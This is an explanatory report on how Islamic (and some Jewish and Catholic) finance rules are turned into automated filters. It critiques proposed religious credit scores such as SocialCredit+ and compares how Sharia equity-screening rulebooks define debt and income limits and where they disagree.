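# Religious-law rules as automated exclusion filters in finance: whose values are applied and who is excluded

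## What religious law forbids in finance, and what can be screened

Several religions restrict how their followers may lend, borrow and invest. Islam has the most detailed modern rules. The Islamic finance industry, which provides banking, insurance and investment that comply with Sharia, or Islamic law, held an estimated $3.88 trillion to $5.98 trillion in assets in 2024, depending on how broadly the estimator defined the industry. Firms can automate checks for some of these religious rules. An exclusion filter is a software rule that removes a company or person from consideration, or lowers their standing, for conduct the religion forbids. It produces a flag, which is a notice that the software has found a sign of such conduct.

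### Riba, maysir and gharar

Islamic law calls permitted things halal and forbidden things haram. The most important haram thing in finance is riba, the gain that a lender may not take on a loan. If a woman lends her neighbour £1,000 on condition that he returns £1,050, the extra £50 is riba. Most jurists also count bank interest as riba, whether on mortgages or savings, though a minority disagree.

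The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists, formally stated the majority view in *Rulings on Usury-based Bank Transactions and Dealing with Islamic Banks*, a resolution it passed in Jeddah in 1985. The resolution prohibits interest agreed at the start of a loan and any increase on an overdue debt in exchange for more time to pay. Part of the reasoning is that money on its own must not generate profit. HMRC, the UK tax authority, explains in its *Corporate Finance Manual* that under this principle, an owner of capital who wants a return has to take on some of the risk of the enterprise that uses the money.

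Maysir is gambling, and a clear example is a £10 bet on a football match. HMRC's *VAT Finance Manual* defines it more widely to include any transaction made purely to speculate. Whoever writes a filter therefore has to decide whether buying and selling shares within the same afternoon counts as maysir.

Gharar is excessive uncertainty in a contract, and it can make the contract invalid. For example, someone might pay £200 for the contents of a locked storage unit that neither the buyer nor the seller has ever opened, so neither knows what is being sold. Jurists tolerate a little uncertainty, since nearly every sale carries some (a used car may have a worn clutch). Gharar is a defect in the terms of a deal, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether a person "has" gharar, as one might ask whether a person gambles or earns interest.

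### Who rules on what is forbidden

No single authority settles these questions for all Muslims. A believer, bank or government can ask a qualified scholar or council for a fatwa, a legal opinion that, unlike a judge's ruling, is not binding by itself. Scholars usually reason within a school of law (madhhab), an established tradition of interpretation. The four main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and Shia Muslims have their own. The schools can reach different valid rulings on the same question. For example, Shafi'i jurists forbid merchants to resell any goods before taking possession of them, while Maliki jurists forbid this only for food.

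An Islamic bank needs a single ruling on whether its products and operations comply with Sharia, and it gets one from its Sharia board, a panel of scholars. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Shari'a Supervisory Board (SSB)* (2017) requires every Bahraini Islamic bank to have a board of at least three scholars. These banks must also follow the standards of the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), a Bahrain-based body whose Sharia standards are widely used.

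Sharīʻah governance varies by country. *Guiding Principles for Effective Supervision of Sharīʻah Governance* (2025), a standard from the Islamic Financial Services Board (IFSB), the industry's international prudential body, allows for boards at individual institutions and a central or national authority above them. The central authority's pronouncements bind the banks in some countries and are only advice in others. Two banks with equally sincere boards may therefore sell different products, and a filter built on one board's rulings might not suit the other bank.

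### The contract, the company and the person

A filter can check whether a contract charges interest and whether both sides know the price and the goods. The evidence is mostly in the document, and the bank can rewrite a document that fails.

It can also judge a company, or how a customer will use the money. GIB's *Do You Know Murabaha?*, a leaflet from a Gulf bank, tells customers that buying and selling is allowed unless the goods themselves break the rules, as alcohol, pork and tobacco do. Investors apply the same idea to shares. HMRC's list of forbidden sectors includes gambling, pornography, arms, conventional financial services and cinema. Few large companies are entirely free of interest or of some forbidden sideline, so rulebooks (published sets of screening criteria) set numerical limits on how much is allowed. Supervisors have taken up this kind of screening too. The IFSB standard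 devotes a principle to whether an institution's investments keep meeting the approved criteria.

Or a filter can judge a person, by asking whether the applicant has gambled, earned interest or done something else that the religion forbids.

In practice, a bank can make these judgements separately. A bank that refuses to finance slot machines for a devout customer who has never placed a bet is judging the use of the money. If it sells a family car on credit to a man who bets every Saturday, it has judged the goods and the contract but not his gambling.

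### How a cost-plus sale meets the rule

Islamic banks usually deal with the ban on interest by changing the contract. A common method is murabaha, a sale at cost plus a disclosed profit. In HMRC's example, a customer wants something that costs £10,000 but does not have the cash. The bank buys it, takes title, and sells it to the customer for £15,000, payable in instalments or on a later date. The bank earns £5,000 from a sale, whereas an ordinary lender would earn interest on a loan.

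The order of events carries most of the legal weight. AAOIFI's standard on these sales, whose text appears in IM Research's *Murabahah*, sets out the conditions:

1. The bank must buy from a genuine third party. If the customer sold the bank his own car and bought it back on credit, he would simply walk away with cash and a larger debt, so such a sale is void.
2. The bank must own and possess the item before reselling it. Possession puts the risk on the bank: if the car burns in that interval, the bank bears the loss.
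3. When the two sides sign, they must both know the price and the bank's profit, and neither may float with a market interest rate afterwards.
4. Once the sale is complete, the price is a fixed debt. The bank may not charge more for its own benefit if the customer pays late.

If the £15,000 is spread over sixty monthly payments of £250, a customer who stops after forty payments owes £5,000. Under the last condition, he still owes £5,000 a year later, whereas an ordinary lender would probably have added interest. As a deterrent, the contract may include a promise to donate a sum if he pays late, but the money has to go to charity and the Sharia board has to know that it does.

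The payments look the same as those on a loan. An ordinary £10,000 loan on the same schedule would carry interest of about 1.4% a month, or roughly 19% a year. For value added tax, HMRC treats the £5,000 as payment for being allowed to defer. Critics within Islam have long complained that such sales hide interest behind paperwork. Defenders reply that the bank owned the asset and bore the risk of losing it.

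That defence fails if the purchase is not real. A fatwa on IslamQA, a website that answers questions about Islamic law, classes it as a riba loan when a bank merely writes a cheque for a 100,000-riyal car and collects 170,000 riyals from the customer. The same sums could be lawful if the bank had first bought the car and taken possession of it. The fatwa also requires the bank to move the car out of the showroom, whereas AAOIFI accepts control of the documents that represent possession. A bank that holds the papers while the car stays in the showroom would satisfy AAOIFI but not the fatwa, and a filter can apply only one of these rules at a time.

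Under AAOIFI's standard, the bank must check a few things about the customer to protect the sale and the debt. If the supplier is his relative, for instance, the bank must verify that the sale is not a sham. It may also take a security deposit as a sign that he can pay. None of the conditions depends on what else he does, such as whether he gambles or keeps an interest-bearing savings account.

Customers do not have to be Muslim to use Islamic financial products. HMRC's *Savings and Investment Manual* describes alternatives to interest-bearing deposits and loans as open to "Muslims (or anyone else)", and the UK government's *Tax simplification for alternative finance* likewise describes products for followers and non-followers of the faith. The usual entry requirements are not religious either. For car finance in the United Arab Emirates, *Discover how Murabaha Auto Finance works*, a guide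 from the Abu Dhabi bank ADCB, lists a minimum salary (usually 5,000 dirhams a month), an identity card and residence visa, proof of employment and bank statements. Those statements can show interest received and payments to a betting site, which the bank could use to judge an applicant on religious grounds, but its published criteria do not include such a judgement.

### Jewish and Catholic comparisons

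Jewish law has its own ban on interest, which applies to loans between Jews. Lenders can comply by using a heter iska, a document that recasts a loan as an investment. Suppose a baker needs £10,000 for a new oven. The financier invests the money in the bakery, with a claim on profits and some exposure to loss. To report that there was no profit, the baker must meet a demanding standard of proof, such as a solemn oath. He can avoid this by paying a sum agreed in advance, say £500, and he normally does. The result resembles a loan at 5%, much as murabaha resembles a loan at 19%. Unlike the Islamic rule, the Jewish rule depends on who the parties are, so an automated check might need to know whether each of them is Jewish, though it would not need to know how observant they are.

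The US Conference of Catholic Bishops last revised its investment guidelines in 2021. The guidelines direct the conference's own money away from companies involved in abortion, pornography and certain weapons, among other things, and encourage the conference to use its shareholder votes to change how companies behave. They do not prohibit interest as such. A Catholic fund that follows them may exclude a drug manufacturer, but it has no reason to ask about its own savers' private conduct.

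### How a credit score works

Lenders judge people on whether they will pay, and credit scoring is a statistical way of doing this. *Constructing Trustworthy and Safe Communities on a Blockchain-Enabled Social Credits System* (2018) defines it as using historical data to predict the probability that a borrower will default or fall behind. The lender fits a model to past loans whose outcomes it knows. The model weights facts about those borrowers, such as income, existing debts or missed payments, according to their association with default. For a new applicant, it adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability or a score.

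The lender then chooses a cut-off on commercial grounds. A lender that earns £1,000 on each repaid loan and loses £6,000 on each default breaks even when one borrower in seven (about 14%) defaults, so it refuses anyone whose predicted risk is higher. If a hundred applicants each have a predicted risk of 20%, it rejects them all, although eighty would have repaid if the prediction is right. A credit score makes mistakes about individuals even when it is accurate about groups. But the lender eventually learns which of the applicants it accepted repaid, and it can use that to correct the model.

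Islamic lenders' interest in credit scoring has also been about whether applicants will repay, not how devout they are. *Would credit scoring work for Islamic finance?* (2014) examined whether statistical models could improve on the case-by-case judgement that Islamic finance houses in the UK then used. It aimed to count the accepted applicants who turned out to be bad credit risks and the rejected applicants who would have been good ones.

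### From the contract to the applicant's own life

The spread of alternative data and software that can read posts and pictures cheaply make a different use of scoring possible. Alternative data is information that does not come from credit records. *Cracking the Credit Code*, from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, lists call and text metadata, location, shopping behaviour and social media connections among its examples. SocialCredit+, a proposed credit-scoring system, combines the data and the software by searching applicants' public social media for signs of conduct that Islamic law forbids.

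*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) distinguishes ordinary credit scoring, which analyses financial flows, from the social scoring that European Union law prohibits, which uses personal or behavioural data from contexts with no evident bearing on the decision. Using a photograph from a casino seems closer to social scoring, at least until somebody shows that such photographs predict default.

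The ban on riba prohibits a bank from lending at interest, and a bank that sells a car by murabaha complies with it whoever the buyer is. To refuse a buyer because he once earned interest elsewhere, the bank needs a further premise. It might hold that Islamic law forbids it to deal with people who do such things, which is a question for its Sharia board. Or, in the case of gambling, it might hold that people who gamble default more often. Loan records can test that claim, and a secular lender could also act on the result.

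## Credit scores that claim to follow Islamic law

Aslam and Aslam proposed SocialCredit+ in a June 2025 paper. Its unusual feature is a layer of software that applies Islamic law to what the system finds. The use of social media is not new. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* cites a sizable body of research that adds other kinds of data to financial records, including a 2016 study of credit scoring with social network data.

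### How SocialCredit+ would work

A chatbot first asks the applicant for consent, then collects their public profiles. Software analyses the posts, biographies, images and friend networks in those profiles and combines the results into a picture of how the applicant behaves. The friend network is evidence about the applicant only if people tend to resemble their friends. Those friends have not applied for anything, and the chatbot does not ask for their consent.

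The Sharia layer then flags what Aslam and Aslam call "non-halal indicators". Suppose Yusuf wants £8,000 to buy a van, and one of his public photographs shows him at a roulette table. The image software might label the photograph "casino", and the Sharia layer might match that label to maysir and raise a flag. The flag would count as one factor in his score.

Riba would be much harder to find this way, because interest on savings appears in bank statements and few people post about it. A woman with £20,000 in an interest-bearing account could pass a filter that catches Yusuf, even though Islamic banking is built on the prohibition of riba. "Non-halal" is also a broader term than anything in the law of contracts. It could cover drinking a glass of wine at a wedding, which has no obvious connection with buying a van.

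Finally, a language model writes an explanation of the decision. A language model is software, like that behind ChatGPT, that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own, it relies on what it absorbed in training, and it can produce a fluent ruling that no scholar ever gave. SocialCredit+ tries to limit this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model gets relevant documents to work from. It usually goes like this:

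1. The developers split a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, into short passages. They convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question comes in, such as why Yusuf's score fell, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. The software gives the model those passages along with the question.
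4. The model writes an answer that draws on them.

The quality of the answer is limited by the passages it is based on. If the knowledge base contained AAOIFI's standard on murabaha, the model could correctly explain when the bank must own the van. But the standard has no condition about whether the buyer gambles, so it would not justify lowering Yusuf's score.

The software can give a well-sourced explanation for a mistaken flag. If Yusuf's photograph came from a charity evening with toy money, the software could still retrieve a sound ruling against gambling and produce an equally convincing explanation.

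Aslam and Aslam's abstract does not list the acts that count as non-halal, name the scholars or rulebook behind the list, or give the number of points a flag deducts. It also contains no error rates or test on real applicants. It offers synthetic scenarios, meaning invented cases, to illustrate how social signals become parts of a score. Invented cases can show that the components fit together, but not how often a flag is correct, because whoever invents the applicant also decides what he did. Showing whether people with flags default more often would take real loans with known outcomes. The abstract contains no such loan records, and no Sharia board's ruling against dealing with flagged people.

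### An Islamic score with no religious rule

Other scores are labelled Islamic but don't check anyone's conduct. Mukit, Hasan and colleagues (2026) present a method they call Shariah-compliant in *Machine Learning & Artificial Intelligence Powered Credit Scoring Models for Islamic Microfinance Institutions*. Microfinance means small loans and other financial services for poor people, many of whom have no credit history.

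The team had data on 1,275 farmers, with one transaction figure for each of 52 weeks, though 53% of the weekly values were missing. They added up each farmer's figures and classed the farmer as creditworthy if the total was above the median for all the farmers. They then trained several models on 80% of the farmers to predict this classification from the same weekly figures, and tested them on the other 255.

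This makes the task circular. If the median is 4,000 and a farmer's weekly figures add up to 4,600, the farmer is above the median, and simple addition would classify every farmer correctly. The models had to learn an approximation of that sum from examples. The best of them, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right about 95% of the time.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for another model, gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. Its F1 score is 0.91 in the abstract but 0.84 in the results table, which lists 0.95 for the random forest. An F1 score combines precision, here the share of farmers classed as creditworthy who met the definition, with recall, the share of farmers meeting the definition whom the model identified. Either figure measures how well the model reproduces a definition based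 on addition.

The third model, linear regression, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It predicted the farmers' totals slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. Given the same weekly figures that made up the totals, it should have predicted them perfectly, because a total is those figures added together with a weight of one each. Mukit and colleagues attribute the poor result to non-linear patterns in the data, but the model's inputs probably differed slightly from the figures used for the totals, perhaps because of how the team handled the missing weeks.

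The classification is a poor guide to repayment. A farmer who sells one small crop a year may pay every instalment, and a trader with a high total may default. Because the cutoff is the median, about half the farmers fail even if all of them would have repaid. If a blank week counted as zero, a farmer could fail merely because nobody recorded his sales. The team acknowledges that its models could not properly assess clients with low or irregular balances, who are common in microfinance, and could therefore treat them unfairly.

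The paper includes a separate model of loan default that is much closer to an ordinary credit score. It uses loan size, annual income, debt relative to income and repayment history. Its reported accuracy is 46%, lower than the 50% expected from random guessing if half the borrowers had defaulted.

The classification is even less informative about compliance with Islamic law. Two farmers with identical weekly figures would get the same result even if one grew tobacco and the other wheat, or if only one of them gambled. The claim to be Sharia-compliant rests on general aims such as fairness and transparency, and on a proposal to keep the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The team concedes in its limitations section that the study did not include using a blockchain for this purpose.

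An Islamic lender could still use such a score, because the ban on riba (interest) applies to the contract. An applicant told that a credit score is "Sharia-compliant" therefore can't tell whether the score takes their religious conduct into account or is merely used by a lender that avoids interest.

### Learning from a lender's past decisions

The 2014 UK study *Would credit scoring work for Islamic finance?* had a similar problem with its outcome. The paper, which describes itself as the first application of credit scoring models in Islamic finance, used 487 applications to one UK finance house, which had accepted 336 and rejected 151. The models used fifteen facts about each applicant and the loan, including income. The most influential were monthly expenses, age and marital status.

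None of the fifteen was a religious test. One recorded whether applicants had an overdraft and another whether they had a credit card, and both often involve interest. The researchers treated these as ordinary financial information, though they could have used either as a riba filter without collecting more data.

The models learned to predict whether the lender had approved an applicant, not whether the applicant would repay. According to the study, all the accepted applicants appear to have repaid, so the data contained no defaults for the models to learn from. The best model, a neural network, agreed with the lender in 83.5% of test cases. The researchers treated the remaining 16.5% as the share of applicants who should have been rejected. Because the lender had rejected 31%, they concluded that it could have accepted another 14.5% of applicants.

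That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 16.5% is the share of cases in which the model and the lender disagreed, including people the lender accepted and the model would have turned away. Nobody knows which of the people the lender rejected would have repaid, because they never got the money. The model might be reproducing the lender's judgement, including any mistakes in it.

### Counting zakat as evidence of creditworthiness

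Katterbauer and Moschetta (2022) included religious conduct in a score in *A deep learning approach to risk management modeling for Islamic microfinance*. They used data on about 30,000 borrowers and applicants at an Islamic microfinance institution in the Central African Republic. Along with income, collateral and past defaults, the data had a category for Islamic values. It recorded how much zakat (the annual alms that Islam requires from people with enough wealth) a person paid each year, whether they took part in Islamic volunteering, whether they had gone to an Islamic school, and whether they had committed crimes.

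The data had no column for gambling or earning interest. Apart from the questions about crime, the model checked for signs of piety that could count in an applicant's favour, whereas SocialCredit+ checks for signs of forbidden conduct. Either can exclude someone if the lender sets a cut-off and the applicant scores below it.

Katterbauer and Moschetta used random forests to decide who qualified for a loan, sort people into five categories of default risk and estimate the most each could borrow. Crime and zakat were among the strongest influences on who qualified. For default risk, zakat mattered more than the value of the collateral. The researchers interpret large zakat payments as a sign of honesty and concern for others.

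Zakat is also a sign of having money. The usual rate is 2.5% of qualifying wealth, owed only by people whose wealth reaches a threshold. Someone with £10,000 in savings would pay £250, while someone with £300 would normally owe nothing, and both would have done what their religion requires. If people who pay more zakat repay more reliably, this may be because they are richer. To separate the effect of wealth from that of religious observance, the researchers would need to compare people of similar wealth who did and did not pay what they owed, and they do not report doing so. Non-Muslims, who are the majority in the Central African Republic, owe no zakat and would rarely have attended an Islamic school.

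The reported results are also suspiciously good. The model decided who qualified with perfect accuracy, even on data kept aside for testing. No model could predict repayment that well, because even reliable borrowers sometimes fall ill or lose a harvest. Perhaps a simple rule, based on columns the model could see, determined who was labelled "qualified". The researchers attribute the accuracy partly to the way income and collateral determine who qualifies.

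Where applicants' records were incomplete, the researchers filled the gaps with general information on demographics, incomes and social norms from bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations. They do not report how many values they filled in, or in which columns. National statistics might give a plausible income for a market trader, but they can't show whether she volunteers at her mosque.

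The researchers see removing the loan officer's personal views as an advantage of the model. It does remove the officer's view of each applicant, but somebody still had to decide that zakat belongs in a credit score. The researchers applied the model to the institution's data and do not report that the institution used it to approve or refuse anyone.

### What lenders are known to check

There is no public evidence that any lender applies a religious filter to credit applicants. A lender could be doing so privately, since banks rarely publish their scoring models. But the criteria that Islamic lenders do publish are ordinary. Meezan Bank, a Pakistani Islamic bank, asks salaried car-finance customers living abroad for an employment certificate, six months of bank statements and a credit report, much as ADCB does.

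Religious exclusions do appear when the customer is a business. According to a profile published by UNEP FI, the United Nations' sustainable finance partnership, the UK's Gatehouse Bank does not finance businesses in gambling, adult entertainment, tobacco, arms or alcohol. Gatehouse tells brokers that its underwriters assess each home finance application individually. An underwriter there may well worry about frequent betting on a bank statement, but so might one at an ordinary mortgage lender.

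Bank Negara Malaysia's *Deposit or Customer's Investment Fund from Doubtful Sources* records a 2006 resolution by the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council that Islamic institutions do not have to investigate whether a customer's money is halal, haram or a mixture before opening a deposit or investment account. The council did not object to institutions screening the money voluntarily. Because the resolution covers deposits and investments rather than lending, it doesn't settle whether a bank may screen borrowers.

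Banks automate Sharia checks on their own operations. Qorus' *Islamic banks use digital tools to boost compliance and build customer trust* describes a move from periodic Sharia audits to real-time checks. The website AI in Arabia reports that Dubai Islamic Bank and Al Rajhi Bank use AI to monitor transactions for riba and for links to forbidden sectors such as gambling and alcohol. This claim would be stronger if the banks confirmed it, and it concerns transactions, not credit applications. But a bank whose software can recognise a payment to a betting company would need little new technology to count that payment against the customer who made it.

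Some newer companies are well placed to build such a filter. Kestrl, a UK firm that supplies banks with services for Muslim customers, scores creditworthiness from spending habits. *Redefining banking for Muslim customers*, a profile on a UK government website, presents this as a way to give more people access to financial products and does not mention religious exclusions. Thomas's *Banking 4.0* reports that Mal, a planned Islamic bank in the United Arab Emirates, raised $230 million in January 2026 and has in-principle approval from the central bank. Entrepreneur Middle East's *The Finance Frontier 2026* describes Mal as designed from the start to use AI in compliance and risk management. A bank could keep these functions separate, using compliance to check its contracts and risk management to assess its borrowers, or it could let a religious flag from compliance lower a borrower's credit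 score.

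## Turning a prohibition into a number: how companies are screened

Regulators and index providers have screened companies under Islamic law since the 1990s. An index is a weighted list of shares, and many investment funds copy one. When a provider drops a company from its Islamic index, the funds that copy that index have to sell the company's shares. The screen usually removes companies in forbidden lines of business first, then companies whose accounts show too much interest.

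### Screening by line of business

FTSE Russell's *FTSE Yasaar Global Equity Shariah Index Series* (2026) excludes companies involved in conventional finance, alcohol, pork and other non-halal food, tobacco, arms, and an entertainment category that covers casinos, pornography, cinema, music and hotels. MSCI (2025) has a similar list. Since November 2021 it has treated online dating as adult entertainment, but it allows matrimonial services. It excludes hotel operators, except those in predominantly Islamic countries that offer Sharia-compliant activities.

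The list in Securities Commission Malaysia's *Shariah-Compliant Securities Screening Methodology* does not name arms, music or hotels, but the regulator's Shariah Advisory Council can add or remove activities. The council removed condoms from the list in 2021, according to the commission's *Resolutions of the Shariah Advisory Council of the SC*.

The usual limit is 5% of revenue or income from all forbidden activities together, so small differences in definition can change whether a company passes. Suppose a supermarket earns 4% of its revenue from wine and 3% from cigarettes. FTSE Yasaar's rules cover vendors of both, so the supermarket fails with 7%. MSCI's definition of alcohol names producers, bars and pubs but not shops, so only the 3% from cigarettes would count and, ignoring any interest income, the supermarket would pass.

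### Screening the accounts

A sector list can't screen out riba, because a company in any sector, such as a shoemaker, may pay interest on bank loans and earn it on deposits. The second stage therefore limits interest-bearing debt and interest-bearing assets as a share of the company's size. Some rulebooks also limit receivables (money that customers owe), because Islamic law restricts the sale of debts and cash, and selling shares in a company that holds little else comes close to selling those assets directly.

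Size can mean market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, or total assets, which come from the accounts. FTSE Russell's second rulebook, *FTSE IdealRatings Islamic Indices Screening* (2024), uses as its denominator the average market value over 24 months or total assets, whichever is larger. *When Values-Based Screens Disagree*, by Qadi, Sharma and Medda (first posted in December 2025 and revised in late 2026), gives AAOIFI's limits as 30% of current market value. The Dow Jones and S&P limits below took effect in September 2026.

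| Rulebook | Denominator | Debt | Cash and interest-bearing assets | Receivables plus cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAOIFI | Current market value | 30% | 30% | No limit |
| Dow Jones Islamic | 24-month average market value | 30% | 30% | No limit |
| S&P Shariah | 36-month average market value | 30% | 30% | No limit |
| FTSE Yasaar | Total assets | 33.333% | 33.333% | 50% |
| FTSE IdealRatings | 24-month average market value, or total assets if larger | 33% | 33% | No limit |
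| MSCI main series | Total assets | 33.33% | 33.33% | 70% |
| MSCI M-Series | 36-month average market value | 33.33% | 33.33% | 49% |
| Securities Commission Malaysia | Total assets | 33% | 33% | No limit |

Malaysia counts only conventional debt and deposits, so money a company raised through sukuk, the Islamic counterpart of bonds, does not count against it. MSCI makes the same allowance only for a dozen countries on its list, including Malaysia, Pakistan and the Gulf states.

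### One company under several rules

Suppose a company has £32 million of interest-bearing debt and £95 million of total assets. Its current market value is £100 million, and its average market value over 24 months is £110 million.

The company fails AAOIFI's rule because its debt is 32% of its market value. Dow Jones divides the same debt by the 24-month average market value and gets 29.1%, so the company passes. FTSE Yasaar divides by assets and gets 33.7%, just over its limit. FTSE's other rulebook, IdealRatings, uses the average market value because it is larger than the assets, so the company passes at 29.1%.

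If the share price now rises by 10%, the company's market value becomes £110 million, and it passes AAOIFI's test as well, even though it has not repaid any of its debt.

In Malaysia, the company would fail with a ratio of 33.7% if all its debt were conventional. If £5 million of the debt were sukuk, the ratio would be 28.4% and the company would pass.

The company's previous status matters too. Dow Jones has a buffer of two percentage points on either side of its limit, so a company at 29.1% that was already compliant stays in. One that was previously excluded stays out until it meets the limits at three evaluations in a row or its ratios fall below the buffer. FTSE Yasaar monitors companies between 31.667% and 35% before changing their status, so our company might keep its place for now. MSCI limits newcomers to 30% debt but lets existing members go up to 33.33%, and sometimes a little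 higher.

Buffers keep funds from having to buy and sell the same share every few months. But they also allow two companies with identical accounts to have different religious labels, which is hard to explain from the prohibition of riba.

### The changes of September 2026

The limits themselves move. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Islamic Market Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) lowered the debt limit from 33% to 30% and brought back a limit on cash, also at 30%. On June 2026 data, this cut the number of compliant stocks from 7,323 to 6,360 out of 13,614, or from 53.8% to 46.7%. (The announcement puts the non-compliant stocks under the new rules at 7,524. The total implies 7,254, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

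S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Shariah Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) made the same two changes to the S&P index family, which uses a different denominator and screens a larger universe of stocks. The compliant share of that universe fell from 54.7% to 46.1%, a net loss of 1,852 stocks.

Both families had dropped their cash limits three years earlier, in September 2023. A company with no debt, and with bank deposits worth 40% of its average market value, would have been non-compliant in August 2023, compliant a month later, and non-compliant again from September 2026. The provider says the new rules align with the opinion of its Shariah board, but the announcements do not include the board's reasoning.

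Other rulebooks have also changed, sometimes becoming less strict. MSCI raised the limit on receivables plus cash in its main series from 33.33% to 70% after a consultation in 2024. In February 2026 Pakistan's securities regulator, SECP (2026), revised the criteria for its main Islamic share index to align them with international benchmarks.

### How often the rulebooks disagree

Comparisons since at least 2007 have found that different standards accept different companies. Qadi, Sharma and Medda, of University College London, measured this on a much larger scale. They wrote software versions of seven rulebooks (AAOIFI, Dow Jones, S&P, FTSE Yasaar, both MSCI series and Malaysia) and applied them to 1.34 million security-months of US data from 1999 to 2024. A security-month is one share in one month.

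Removing forbidden sectors and incomplete records left 939,826 cases. The share failed all seven rulebooks in 46.3% of them, passed all seven in 17.9%, and passed some but not others in the remaining 35.9%. Only about a third of the cases that passed at least one rulebook passed all seven.

Disagreement rises to 47.3% when the test for forbidden income is removed and only the financial ratios are applied. The researchers had no good data on forbidden income, so they used a rough substitute that included harmless items such as gains from selling property. Many companies failed that substitute test under every rulebook, which produced a lot of agreement. The higher figure is probably the better measure of disagreement due to the ratios themselves.

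Qadi and colleagues applied all seven rulebooks to the whole period, although several did not exist in the earlier years. The result does not depend on this, since the overall rate was still 38.8% from September 2015, when all seven were in force. Pairs of rulebooks disagreed most, at about 25–27%, when one divided by market value and the other by assets. Now that Dow Jones and S&P have adopted AAOIFI's 30% limit, those three may agree more often, but they still use three different denominators.

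### When the share price decides

AAOIFI limits a company's debt to 30% of its market value, so a company with £32 million of debt meets the limit only while its market value is at least £106.7 million. Its managers have much less control over the share price than over the debt.

When US shares lost their compliant status under AAOIFI's rule, a change in market value was enough by itself to cause the breach in 65.6% of cases, including a few in which the number of shares changed. The share price alone was enough in 63.5%. In 39.2% of breaches, every accounting figure was the same as the month before. But under the asset-based rules, most breaches came from the companies' own debt, cash or receivables. A 2026 working paper by Sandeep Rai, using quarterly data on S&P 500 companies, also attributed most changes under AAOIFI's debt screen (54%) to price.

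Many of these exclusions were brief. About half of the breaches caused by the denominator alone reversed within three months, compared with 11% of those caused by the accounts alone. Price-driven breaches tend to be small, which explains part of the difference. Among breaches of similar size, after allowing for some other differences between the companies, the gap shrank from 36 percentage points to about 15.

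Averaging the market value makes shares change status much less often. The researchers held the debt limit at 30% and changed only the denominator. Each month, 2.51% of shares changed status with current market value, 1.03% with a 24-month average, and 0.84% with total assets. Raising the limit from 30% to 33% let more companies in but barely affected the number of changes.

Averaging can delay a company's exclusion. Suppose the company with £32 million of debt had been worth £120 million for two years, then fell to £60 million and stayed there. Its debt would be 53% of its current market value, and AAOIFI's rule would exclude it at once. Under the 24-month average, the ratio would not exceed 30% until the sixth month, and the Dow Jones buffer could keep the company in for longer. Qadi and colleagues do not argue that averaging is better under Islamic law. They also point out that a falling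 share price may be an early sign of real trouble that does not yet show in the accounts.

As a result, investors trade a lot. In a simulation, a fund that followed AAOIFI's rule and weighted its holdings by company size traded about 41% of its portfolio a year. About 25 percentage points of that came from selling shares that no longer complied.

All of this describes the researchers' versions of the rules, not the providers' actual decisions, and the difference seems to matter. When the researchers compared a simple version of Malaysia's screen, built from public accounts, with the official lists from 2013 to 2025, the two agreed in 74.7% of 18,528 cases. Companies that passed the simple version were on the official list 94.7% of the time, but so were roughly two in three of those that failed it, judging by the reported error rates. The public data do not separate Islamic from conventional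 debt, which probably explains some of these mistaken exclusions. The comparison also left out companies that had never been on any official list, and including them would have improved the figure.

### What a compliant label is worth

A wrong or unstable label matters more if it affects what a company pays for capital. In a second paper, *The Price of Permission*, Qadi, Sharma and Medda (2026) ask when a change of status moves the share price. They coded a few limits differently than in the first paper, so the two papers' figures do not match exactly.

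The seven rulebooks accepted between 25.6% and 29.3% of US security-months on average. The choice of rulebook can still matter, because rulebooks with similar totals can accept quite different companies.

The paper's main idea is "permitted investor mass", the share of all capital whose owners may hold a stock. It includes unrestricted capital and the capital governed by each rulebook that passes the company. If 80% of capital is unrestricted, 12% follows Dow Jones and 8% follows AAOIFI, the company in the example above, which passes Dow Jones but fails AAOIFI, is open to 92% of capital. In the paper's simplified model, the extra return that investors demand is inversely proportional to this share. If the company then passes AAOIFI too, the extra return falls by 8% and the share price should rise. In the model, the amount of money that follows each rulebook therefore matters more than the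 number of rulebooks that approve a company.

The September 2023 rule change made 313 US companies newly eligible under Dow Jones or S&P rules without any change in their businesses, so it was a natural test of whether eligibility raises share prices. The researchers found no reliable rise compared with similar companies that stayed ineligible. The method is fairly noisy, because it showed an apparent effect of about 2% in September 2020, when there was no such rule change.

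The results for Malaysia were more positive. Its regulator publishes one official list twice a year, and the team studied 410 additions of companies that were already trading. Over roughly ten trading days, their shares gained 0.9 percentage points more than those of similar companies, which could easily be chance. Among the 295 whose shares traded more actively, the gain was 1.76 points, and chance was a less likely explanation. But the effect did not grow steadily with trading activity, and the estimate became imprecise when the team compared companies only within the same industry. The team also could not show that the buyers were Sharia-constrained investors. It seems plausible that an official label moves prices in a market where many investors follow it, but this evidence is modest.

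### Where the 5% tolerance comes from

Modern jurists settled on the 5% allowance for forbidden income as a working measure of a small amount. It does not appear in the Qur'an or the hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. The jurists broadly argue that hardly any listed company avoids interest altogether, that a minor shareholder cannot make a company avoid it, and that a small forbidden part does not change the character of a mainly lawful business. Some jurists reject this argument and allow no forbidden income.

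The limits near one third have an older but only loosely related precedent in a well-known hadith, in which Muhammad told a companion that he could leave up to a third of his wealth by bequest, and that a third was a lot. Jurists have borrowed the fraction as a general boundary between little and much. AAOIFI's *Financial Paper (Shares and Bonds)* (2021) uses it in a related way, permitting trade in the shares of a company that has more cash and debts than tangible assets if the tangible assets are at least one third, because the cash and debts can then count as secondary.

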